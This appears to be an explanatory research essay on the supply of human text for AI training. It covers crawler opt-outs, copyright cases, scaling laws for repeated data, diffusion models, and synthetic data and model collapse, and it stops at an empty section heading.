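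Below that scale, filtering still helps, though the best filter seems to be less strict for larger models. Reflection sorted its English web text into twenty quality tiers and tested how many to keep. Keeping the top three worked best at the smallest scale tested and keeping the top six worked best at the largest, so it kept nine for the full model. At NVIDIA, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) had already made a similar trade-off in *Nemotron-CC*. Their 6.3-trillion-token dataset, partly rewritten by models, matched DCLM on MMLU and contained four times as many unique real tokens.

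Small models show the opposite pattern, as the capacity argument predicts. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a 350-million-parameter German model trained on 200 billion tokens of strictly filtered and repeated text beat a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of randomly chosen text.

If larger models can learn from lower-quality pages, the usable stock of text grows with compute, and training uses it up somewhat later.

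### Sites that turn AI crawlers away

Website owners can list the crawlers they don't want in a file called robots.txt, though obeying it is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports an audit of 14,000 web domains behind three common training datasets, carried out by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens came from domains that fully barred at least one major AI or archiving crawler. By April 2024 that share had risen to 5% to 7%, and to 20% to 33% among the largest and best-maintained domains. Terms of service restricted even more, about 45% of the tokens in C4, one of the three datasets, but most crawlers ignore those terms.

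Later counts differ widely because they sample different parts of the web. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPTBot was blocked by 10.6% of the top million sites and 25.2% of the top thousand. Andrews, in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, reports that nearly 40% of top sites blocked AI bots in 2026, using data from Zyte, which sells web scraping. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million ordinary sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found that only 0.7% to 3.8% opted out of AI training. Lists of sites taken from Common Crawl also understate refusals because they leave out sites that block its crawler, and in Slovakia they missed about a third.

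Many owners never made the choice themselves. Lawenda traced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones to default settings at shop platforms and hosting companies, so one company's decision can close or reopen thousands of sites. Cloudflare has more of this power than most because it carries traffic for a large part of the web. Since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers in its network, where a block works even if the crawler doesn't comply voluntarily. Blocking can hurt publishers, however. PPC Land reports research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

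Developers have lost little so far from sites opting out. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed from FineWeb-Edu every site that barred AI crawlers as of January 2025, which took out 8% of the tokens. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one with those sites and one without. The model trained without them averaged 42.8 on general-knowledge tests and the other averaged 42.5, a negligible difference. Also removing 1,158 news publishers changed almost nothing, probably because other sites republish the same facts. But leaving out the major publishers noticeably hurt the model's biomedical knowledge.

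Both models saw the same number of tokens, so the experiment measures the effect of losing particular sources, not of having less text overall. Refusals also do little about pages that crawlers have already copied. Common Crawl respects robots.txt at the time of each visit, and its old snapshots remain available. The restrictions therefore mainly cut off new text, unless developers apply current refusals to older crawls, as *Apertus* (2025) did for its open model.

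### Books, courts and licences

Lawenda explains that EU copyright rules allow text and data mining of lawfully accessible content unless the rightholder has opted out in machine-readable form, and that the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs.

American courts have had to decide whether training counts as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning print books the company had bought. But he refused to excuse the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. The company agreed to settle that claim for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

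Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but on the narrower ground that the authors who sued had offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because large numbers of machine-written books could undercut the originals. Neither decision binds other courts.

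The money in the settlement matters more than the amount of text. If a book averages 100,000 words, or about 125,000 tokens, the half-million books in the settlement hold some 60 billion tokens, less than half a percent of a 15-trillion-token dataset. At the settlement price of $3,000 a book, a trillion tokens would cost $24 billion. If buying and scanning a copy costs $20, which is only a guess, they would cost $160 million. Alsup's approval of scanning therefore left developers a far cheaper option than paying settlement prices.

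The licences AI companies have bought mostly give them access to particular archives. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Google's with Reddit about $60 million a year. Such deals can also cover new material and the right to display it in chatbot answers, so these totals don't show how much the companies paid for training text alone.

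### Text outside the open web

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes a shortage of data quantity from shortages of quality and of coverage (knowledge and skills missing from the existing data). The distinction is useful here because most other stocks of human data add quality or coverage more readily than quantity.

Google estimated in 2010 that about 130 million distinct book titles existed. At 125,000 tokens each, they would come to about 16 trillion tokens, roughly the size of FineWeb. Scanned and digital documents already supply some training text. The Olmo 3 developers collected 238 million academic PDFs, which yielded almost a trillion tokens after filtering. To choose their data mix, they trained many tiny models on different proportions. The resulting mix drew 13.6% of its tokens from these papers, although they made up only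 10% of the pool. This suggests that academic papers are at least as good per token as web text.

Transcribed speech also counts as text, but video archives contain less of it than their size suggests. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed over a million hours of YouTube. At 150 words a minute, a million hours is only about 11 billion tokens. Users upload around 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and even if someone were talking the whole time, a year's uploads would yield about 3 trillion tokens.

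Private text is plentiful. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data. OpenMined promotes access to private data, and its figure counts bytes of every kind, so it is a poor guide to the amount of useful text. OpenMined also gives a more useful figure, that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day by mid-2025. If prompts average 50 tokens, that makes about 46 trillion tokens a year, though many prompts must be near-repeats or pasted from elsewhere. Models could also learn from company records and health data about work that rarely appears online, but thousands of separate owners hold them.

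The supply is also very uneven between languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites figures from the tracker W3Techs that put Chinese at 1.3% of web content and English at nearly half. Much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners don't share it with outside developers. Filtering can reduce a small supply further. In the crawl snapshot that *From Data to Device* (2026) describes, 0.83% of documents were German, and 0.08% were left after cleaning and deduplication.

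Text in other languages fills part of the gap. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were trained on about as many tokens as Meta's Llama 3.1, which would have been hard to do with Chinese web pages alone. English pages are a poorer substitute for material on Chinese law, medicine or industry. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets for manufacturing, healthcare, finance and several other fields by 2028.

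## How far does repeating the same text go?

A developer who runs short of fresh text can train on the same text again. The estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens already assumes that repetition multiplies the distinct text by 2 to 5. Newer experiments suggest that the right multiplier depends heavily on the model's size and the training method.

A model leaves much of a text unlearned after one pass. Each training step changes the parameters only slightly, and later steps partly undo the change, so the model still predicts much of a page badly when it trains on it a second time. After enough passes, though, it starts to store details found only on that page, such as which surname follows a particular sentence. As this overfitting sets in, the loss on the training text keeps falling, while the loss on other text levels off and then rises. Researchers therefore judge repetition by the loss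 on held-out text, which the model never trains on, and the losses reported in the rest of this section are of this kind. Overfitting starts sooner when the model is large and the dataset small, because the model can then memorise more of the text.

### The 2023 law

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, set out the law from which most later work starts. They first released it in 2023, after training more than 400 models with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 passes. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of extra passes after the first, the law replaces D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data, D′:

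D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Fitting the formula to the training runs gave an R* of about 15. The formula assumes each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before it, about 6% when R* is 15.

| Passes | Worth, in datasets of fresh text | Worth of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |
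| No limit | 16.0 | 0 |

The popular rule that four passes are almost as good as fresh text comes from work by Muennighoff and colleagues. In the runs that illustrate it, they trained models with 4.2 billion parameters repeatedly on 12 billion unique tokens. Up to four passes, the loss was barely worse than with fresh text, and downstream task scores did not suffer. They judged that by 40 passes, further repetition was worthless.

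Under this law, R* is the same for a model of any size, and another pass never does harm. But in the experiments on 100 million unique tokens, the loss of every model the researchers plotted rose at 200 passes before falling again. They removed most such runs before fitting the formula. They expected that suitable regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages memorising, would prevent the rise.

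### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation by studying how best to train when the text is fixed and compute is unlimited. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens from DCLM, the strictly filtered web dataset, and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With ordinary settings, the loss rose when they used too many passes or too many parameters. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million, even when they tuned the number of passes for each. The best loss they could reach with these settings was 3.75.

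The main remedy was weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so that only patterns the text keeps reinforcing survive. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1. For the two largest models, the best value was 3.2, about 30 times higher, with eight passes over the text. Larger models then did better again, and the loss followed a simple curve:

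L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

N is in billions of parameters here. The second term, 3.43, is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model trained this way on the same 200 million tokens.

Averaging the predictions of several models, called an ensemble, did better still. The models are trained separately on the same text, with different starting parameters and a different order of documents. Three 300-million-parameter models together already beat 3.43. One explanation is that each model learns somewhat different patterns. Large ensembles work best when each model trains for more passes and with less weight decay than would be best for a model used alone, so that it overfits more. Kim and colleagues estimate that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would reach 3.17.

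They measure these gains by how many times as much text the ordinary recipe would need to match them. They extrapolate that it would need 2.29 times as much to match an infinitely large single model and 5.17 times as much to match an infinite ensemble. For the models they actually trained, the factors were 2.09 for one model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75 for an ensemble of five.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one model, but distillation can keep most of the gain in a single model. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The student's loss was 3.36, against 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its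 size, so it kept 83% of the improvement. Even a single 300-million-parameter teacher produced a student that outperformed it.

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and ensembles kept an advantage of about fivefold throughout. Curves fitted to the four points fall at nearly the same rate for all three recipes, which would mean a constant saving at any scale. But each ensemble point is the limit of a curve fitted to the limits of other fitted curves, and Kim and colleagues expect the resulting laws to be noisy. The four points also cover only an eightfold range of dataset sizes, and a 15-trillion-token dataset is more than 9,000 times the size of the largest.

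The same methods helped in a setting closer to current practice. Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the same dataset averaged 39.2%. Some of the improvement came from using smaller batches, not from repetition or ensembling. Training on 4 billion tokens with the settings of the 73-billion-token run gave 30.6%, and smaller batches alone raised that to 34.5%.

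Repetition can help even more in fine-tuning, where a model learns from a small set of worked examples. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for the same number of training steps, many passes over a small set of long reasoning examples could work better than one pass over a larger set. In one comparison using the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the model also lost less of its general knowledge when trained repeatedly on 200 examples than when trained on more examples.

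### When another pass does harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, wrote overfitting into the scaling law itself. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, for up to 16 passes. The runs with repetition were smaller, with at most 500 million parameters and 800 million unique tokens. Their simplest law is:

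L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

In the third term, repeated tokens count as much as fresh ones. The last term adds a penalty that grows with every extra pass, and grows faster when the model is large relative to its unique text. The only new constant is P, which scales the penalty and is about 0.023 with ordinary weight decay.

The two terms have opposite effects, so each combination of model and dataset has a best number of passes. With the published constants, the best number on 200 million unique tokens is about eight for a model with 250 million parameters and about three for one with 1 billion. Training beyond that number makes the model worse.

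This law explained 95% of the variation in loss among the runs that repeated text, compared with 58% for the 2023 law refitted to the same runs. It also fitted the 2023 study's published runs better, once Lovelace and colleagues put back many that the original fit had left out.

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about how to spend extra compute when text is fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing passes somewhat faster than parameters, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend, beyond a certain budget, a larger model and fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues compared the two scaling laws by training the model that each law predicted would be best, given 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The model based on their own law had 2.2 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 17.7 after three passes. The model based on Muennighoff and colleagues' 2023 law had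 950 million parameters and reached 19.3 after seven passes.

Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the 2023 law. Muennighoff and colleagues took their basic Chinchilla constants from data in the original paper, but these explain only 71% of the variation in the team's own one-pass runs. Refitting the constants to those runs raises this to 99%, and the refitted law also recommends larger models and fewer passes.

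That doesn't fully settle the matter, because Muennighoff and colleagues had also tested their advice directly. With 25 billion unique tokens and equal compute, a 6.3-billion-parameter model trained for 9.7 passes reached a loss of 2.359, slightly better than the 2.376 of an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for 7.1 passes. The 2026 results may differ because text was scarcer in those tests. Most of the 2026 models had fewer than one unique token per parameter, while these two had three or four.

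Lovelace and colleagues also help explain why strong weight decay works. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. But it also increased the loss in one-pass training at every compute budget they tried, so it helps only when a developer has much more compute than text. With 250 million unique tokens, they predicted that it would start to help at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP.

### Model size and the value of a repeated token

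If large models overfit sooner, the 2023 law's single R* can't be right for all of them. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the idea of effective data but let R* vary. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, with up to 64 passes, and fitted:

R* = K·(U/N)^(−0.42)·N^(−0.41)

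At 20 unique tokens per parameter, the fitted R* is about 19 for a 14-million-parameter model and 4 for a 600-million-parameter one. At this ratio, each tenfold increase in model size cuts R* by about 60%.

Qin and colleagues use their law to divide training into three regimes. In the compute-bound regime, further passes over the same text still lower the loss. In the data-bound regime, more repetition barely lowers the loss further, and only new text helps. In the model-bound regime, even unlimited new text would not help, and the developer needs a larger model. The compute-bound regime narrows as models grow and as each parameter gets more text. Extrapolating, Qin and colleagues conclude that the four-pass rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained near the Chinchilla ratio, and that larger models should repeat less. They also tried paraphrasing the text with another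 model, which helped mainly small models.

This law still can't represent harm from repetition, because it gives a repeated token a value of at least zero. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that harm was common under heavy repetition. Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared each with two models of the same size, one trained once on the same text and one trained on an equal amount of fresh text. Where the comparison was possible, about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text would have given.

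A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh token at every setting. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens were worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones at four or five passes when total training came to 20 tokens per parameter or fewer, and at about ten passes when it came to 300 tokens per parameter. Model size hardly affected the number of passes.

They attribute the conflicting reports to differences in what the studies held fixed. The penalty for repeating text instead of using fresh text rises almost in proportion to R·N/U. If the amount of unique text, U, stays the same while the model grows, this ratio rises. In one such series, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When the unique text grew along with the model, the ratio stayed about the same and the best number of passes barely changed.

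Researchers still disagree about how the amount of text per parameter affects the value of repeated tokens. Qin and colleagues found that repeated tokens lose value as the text per parameter increases, and Chai and Xiong found the reverse. Chai and Xiong attribute the difference to method. Qin and colleagues calculated the value of repeated tokens from a fitted formula, and where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss causes a large error in that value. Chai and Xiong read the value from measured curves, which seems safer. The question matters for frontier developers because they often train on hundreds of tokens per active parameter.

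How a developer repeats text also matters. With the same number of tokens, Chai and Xiong found a much higher loss when a model trained on one part of the dataset several times before moving to the next, and a higher loss when it repeated a few documents instead of all of them.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a related fault in the Chinchilla formula itself. Because the formula adds separate terms for parameters and data, it predicts that doubling the text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Xu and colleagues trained five sizes of model, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens, tuning the passes and weight decay each time. The benefit of more text grew with the size of the model. They proposed a law called SoftQ that links the two:

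L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

When parameters or text is scarce, the term for the scarce one dominates the bracket, and adding more of the other barely reduces the loss. Fitted only to the runs with up to 300 million tokens, SoftQ predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with about 0.03 for both the Chinchilla formula and the 2023 law.

### Diffusion language models

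Almost all large language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict text from left to right. A masked diffusion model trains on text with a random share of the tokens hidden and learns to fill them in from the text on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model gets a new prediction task each time it sees the same page. However, earlier studies found that in one-pass training, diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss.

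Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, argued that diffusion models make up for this when text is scarce. They trained 100 models of each type, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 passes. On 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models did best at 50 passes, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500. Fitting the 2023 law to the diffusion models gave an R* of about 500 instead of 15. If that held generally, a shortage of text would hardly matter to a developer with enough compute.

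However, the autoregressive models in this comparison trained with weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found far too weak for repeated text. Xu and colleagues reran the comparison on 100 million tokens with both settings. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

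Stronger weight decay improved both autoregressive and diffusion models and removed the diffusion model's lead. The two types also performed about equally at 140 million and 664 million parameters. The small autoregressive lead in the table doesn't prove that autoregressive models are better, because the reported diffusion loss is an upper bound on the true loss. The diffusion models also used the weight decay tuned for the autoregressive models, so better tuning might improve them further.

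*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion. It attributes most of diffusion models' advantage to the random hiding of tokens, and reports that autoregressive models can match or beat them when trained with stronger weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Most of the reported advantage therefore seems to come from the autoregressive models being too weakly regularised.

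Hiding tokens appears to be useful in itself. Xu and colleagues added it to ordinary autoregressive training, so that the model predicts the next token once from the normal text and once from a copy with some tokens hidden. On top of strong weight decay, this lowered the loss by 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest, which they estimate is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Their largest improvement on a downstream test, a 10-point rise in accuracy on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, is less impressive than it looks because accuracy started at 45%, which is worse than guessing.

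### From small experiments to frontier models

The table shows the largest amount of unique text in each set of repetition experiments and how it compares with 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the datasets for Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Most unique text (tokens) | Increase needed to reach 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | At least 25 billion | Up to 600-fold |
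| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion | 9,400-fold |
| Lovelace and colleagues, repeated runs | 500 million | 800 million | 19,000-fold |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million | 38,000-fold |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 30 billion | 500-fold |
| Chai and Xiong, main grid | 361 million | 54 billion | 280-fold |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 2.5 billion | 100 million | 150,000-fold |

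Lovelace and colleagues also checked their law on models with up to 5 billion parameters, though on no more than 500 million unique tokens.

The laws diverge widely when extrapolated this far. The next table extends three of them to larger models, assuming 20 unique tokens per parameter and ordinary weight decay. It shows the most a dataset could be worth with unlimited repetition, as a multiple of its value when used once.

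| Law | 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 750 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 law | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, simplest law | 10.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Qin and colleagues | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

None of these figures is a measurement, and the drop from left to right in the 2026 laws is in doubt. Chai and Xiong saw almost no change in the best number of passes when text grew in proportion to the model. Fits to small experiments can also be badly wrong when extrapolated far beyond them. For example, SoftQ implies that an infinitely large model's loss would approach 0.3 as text became unlimited, while Kim and colleagues' curves level off at about 1.9, even though both studies used DCLM text.

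These differences would move the date when training uses up human text. If repetition makes text worth only 1.2 times as much to frontier models, the 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens are equivalent to 72 to 180 trillion. The date then comes a little over a year earlier than the central estimate, assuming training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If the fivefold saving from ensembles holds at that scale, the date comes about two years later.

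Such savings would take a lot of compute. The 1.4-billion-parameter model that halved the need for text took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, about 1,100 times as much as a compute-optimal single pass over the same 200 million tokens. At 15 trillion tokens, the same ratio would require about 7.6 × 10^28 FLOP, or 76 times the rough estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, runs would reach that size in about three years.

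## Can text written by AI replace human text?

Besides repeating human text, a developer can use a model to generate more training text, called synthetic data. The supply has no fixed limit, because a model can produce as many tokens as the developer pays for. Synthetic data is useful only if the next model learns something from it.

### Where new information could enter

Developers make synthetic text in four main ways: free generation, rephrasing, distillation and filtering by a check.

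In free generation, a model writes from a short prompt, such as a request for a textbook chapter, using only what it has already learned. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) traces the approach to Microsoft's Phi models, the first of which trained on about 7 billion tokens of machine-written textbooks.

In rephrasing, a model rewrites a human document in another style or as questions and answers. The document supplies the facts, so the model needs little knowledge of its own. In Tramel's example, "nearly one-fifth" becomes "close to 20%" in a sentence about solar power's share of California's electricity.

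Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, gives the weaker model knowledge that its own training text may lack. This helps a developer that is behind its competitors, but a developer that already has the strongest model can only distil from a larger model of its own.

Finally, a model can attempt a problem many times while the developer keeps only the attempts that pass a check, such as programs that run correctly. The check adds new information because it comes from outside the model. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, the successful attempts are better than its usual output, and training on them can improve it. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, says in *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview transcribed by thetranscriptdesk, that a model can surpass people by learning from its own successful attempts but not by imitating people.

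These methods overlap. A strong model that rephrases a web page will often add things it knows, for example, which is partly distillation.

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data can't increase the information the data holds about its source. So if a model learned only from certain documents, nothing it writes can reveal more about the world than those documents do. People often cite this as an objection to free generation and rephrasing. But the theorem doesn't limit how much of the available information a model learns in one pass, and a second wording may help the model pick up what it missed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, compare this to training computer vision models on blurred copies of the same images, which has long helped.

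### Model collapse

The best-known argument against synthetic data is that models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). The models lose rare content in the early stage, and by the late stage their output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

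When models train on the output of earlier models, rare content can disappear by chance, even if each model matches the frequencies in its training data exactly. Suppose one document in a million mentions some fact, and a model writes a million documents for its successor. The probability that none of them mentions the fact is about 37%. If that happens, the next model can't learn the fact, and neither can any model trained only on that model's output. Real models also add errors, because their size limits what they can represent and training doesn't find the best parameters.

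Shumailov and colleagues tested whether AI text can replace human text using OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the articles, cut them into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model continue each block with 64 more. The continuations formed a new dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next generation of the model. When they kept no human text after the first round, later models predicted the real articles noticeably worse, although they still learned part of the task. Keeping a random 10% of the original text in every round made the predictions only slightly worse.

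"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" trained a series of language models, each after the first on text generated by the previous one. Its most quoted result is a single example. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with confused sentences about architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

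The experiment's design made collapse more likely than it would be in ordinary pretraining. The team generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out rare ones. Even then, the average damage stopped growing in an earlier version of the experiment. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that perplexity in the 2023 preprint rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model.

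### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

Developers don't normally delete their human text when they obtain synthetic text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore tested both replacing the existing data in each round of training and adding to it. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a dataset as large as the original. Loss on held-out stories rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

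They also proved a version of this for linear regression, where each model learns from labels the previous model produced. The table shows the error the theory implies as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Training data for model number i | Error added by model i | After 10 models | After 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic dataset only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Synthetic data only, but i times as much | 1/i | 2.9 | 5.2 |
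| Original data plus all synthetic datasets | At most 1/i² | At most 1.55 | At most 1.63 |

In the last row, the total never exceeds 1.64, no matter how many models follow. The middle row shows that using more purely synthetic text slows the decline but doesn't stop it, and the TinyStories models behaved the same way. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) found that the decline can be stopped under their assumptions, but the sample has to grow faster than linearly with each generation.

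The experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues also have weaknesses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories dataset, so even the "real" data was synthetic and unusually uniform. In a similar test on photographs of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. A loss that stays level also doesn't show that the added text was as useful as the same amount of new human text.

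### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including a rise of any size in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare content. Two groups disagreed about the same chart, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse, while the other considered it evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

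Some results still suggest that even a small share of synthetic text is dangerous. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Elvis Dohmatob and others in which 1% was enough to cause collapse in a 124-million-parameter model. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives 0.1% as the share at which a model can, in theory, stop improving. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats the warning about small shares and adds that recovery from collapse is nearly impossible.

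Other theoretical work is less pessimistic about mixing real and synthetic data. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) conclude that collapse is unavoidable with synthetic data alone, but estimate the maximum amount that a developer can safely mix with real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also proves that collapse occurs when synthetic data replaces all real data, but argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

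There is wide agreement about replacing human text with AI text, but the answer for mixtures of the two depends on the comparison. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as much higher error than the same amount of natural data would give. By that definition, synthetic text can cause "collapse" in a model even if it improves the model. A developer who has run out of human text can't add more, and should instead compare the model's performance with and without the synthetic text.

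Loss of rare content remains a risk under either comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues consider it the one that deserves attention. An average score can easily hide it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found a similarly uneven effect in Llama 3 8B, whose strong skills tended to improve while its weak ones got worse after repeated fine-tuning on synthetic mathematics problems.

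### Controlled tests of mixtures

Kang and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, ran the largest public test of synthetic text in pretraining. They trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of web text, rephrased web text, machine-written textbooks or mixtures of these. They measured the models' loss on about 15 kinds of human text.

Training on AI-rephrased text alone was no better than training on web text. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. The best share of rephrased text was around 30%. AI-written textbooks did worse than rephrased text. They gave a notably higher loss than web text, both alone and as two-thirds of a mixture. At one-third, they started to help after about 20 billion tokens.

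The web text in this comparison was unfiltered, so some of the speed-up may come from cleaning up bad pages, which an ordinary filter does with less compute. Cleaning can't explain all of the speed-up, because the rephrased text was just as clean when the models trained on it alone.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues used a stronger baseline, the heavily filtered DCLM dataset, in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They had a small model rewrite good web pages in four formats, then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each. Training on DCLM alone gave an average score of 13.77 across 12 benchmarks.

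| Format of the rewritten text | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Every mixture of synthetic and web text beat DCLM, but of the synthetic texts used alone, only the mathematics problems did. In a separate test of proportions, results were best with 60% to 80% synthetic text, about twice the share Kang and colleagues recommend.

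The choice of measure probably explains much of that difference. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary writing, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which consist of short questions. Training on tables with questions raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.72 points but lowered it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. Some of the gain therefore comes from practice with the tests' style.

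Variety in the AI-written text mattered more than how well it followed instructions. Alibaba's Qwen3 followed the instructions for writing mathematics problems perfectly in a sample of 1,000, while the small model SmolLM2 produced complete solutions only 68% of the time. Yet SmolLM2's text trained better models. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen3's 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:", while SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings.

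Larger generators didn't help much either. Niklaus and colleagues saw little benefit above 1 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues saw none above 8 billion. If the benefit came mostly from the generator's own knowledge, a model with 27 or 70 billion parameters should have produced better text. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from the new wording.

### Do the gains shrink as models grow?

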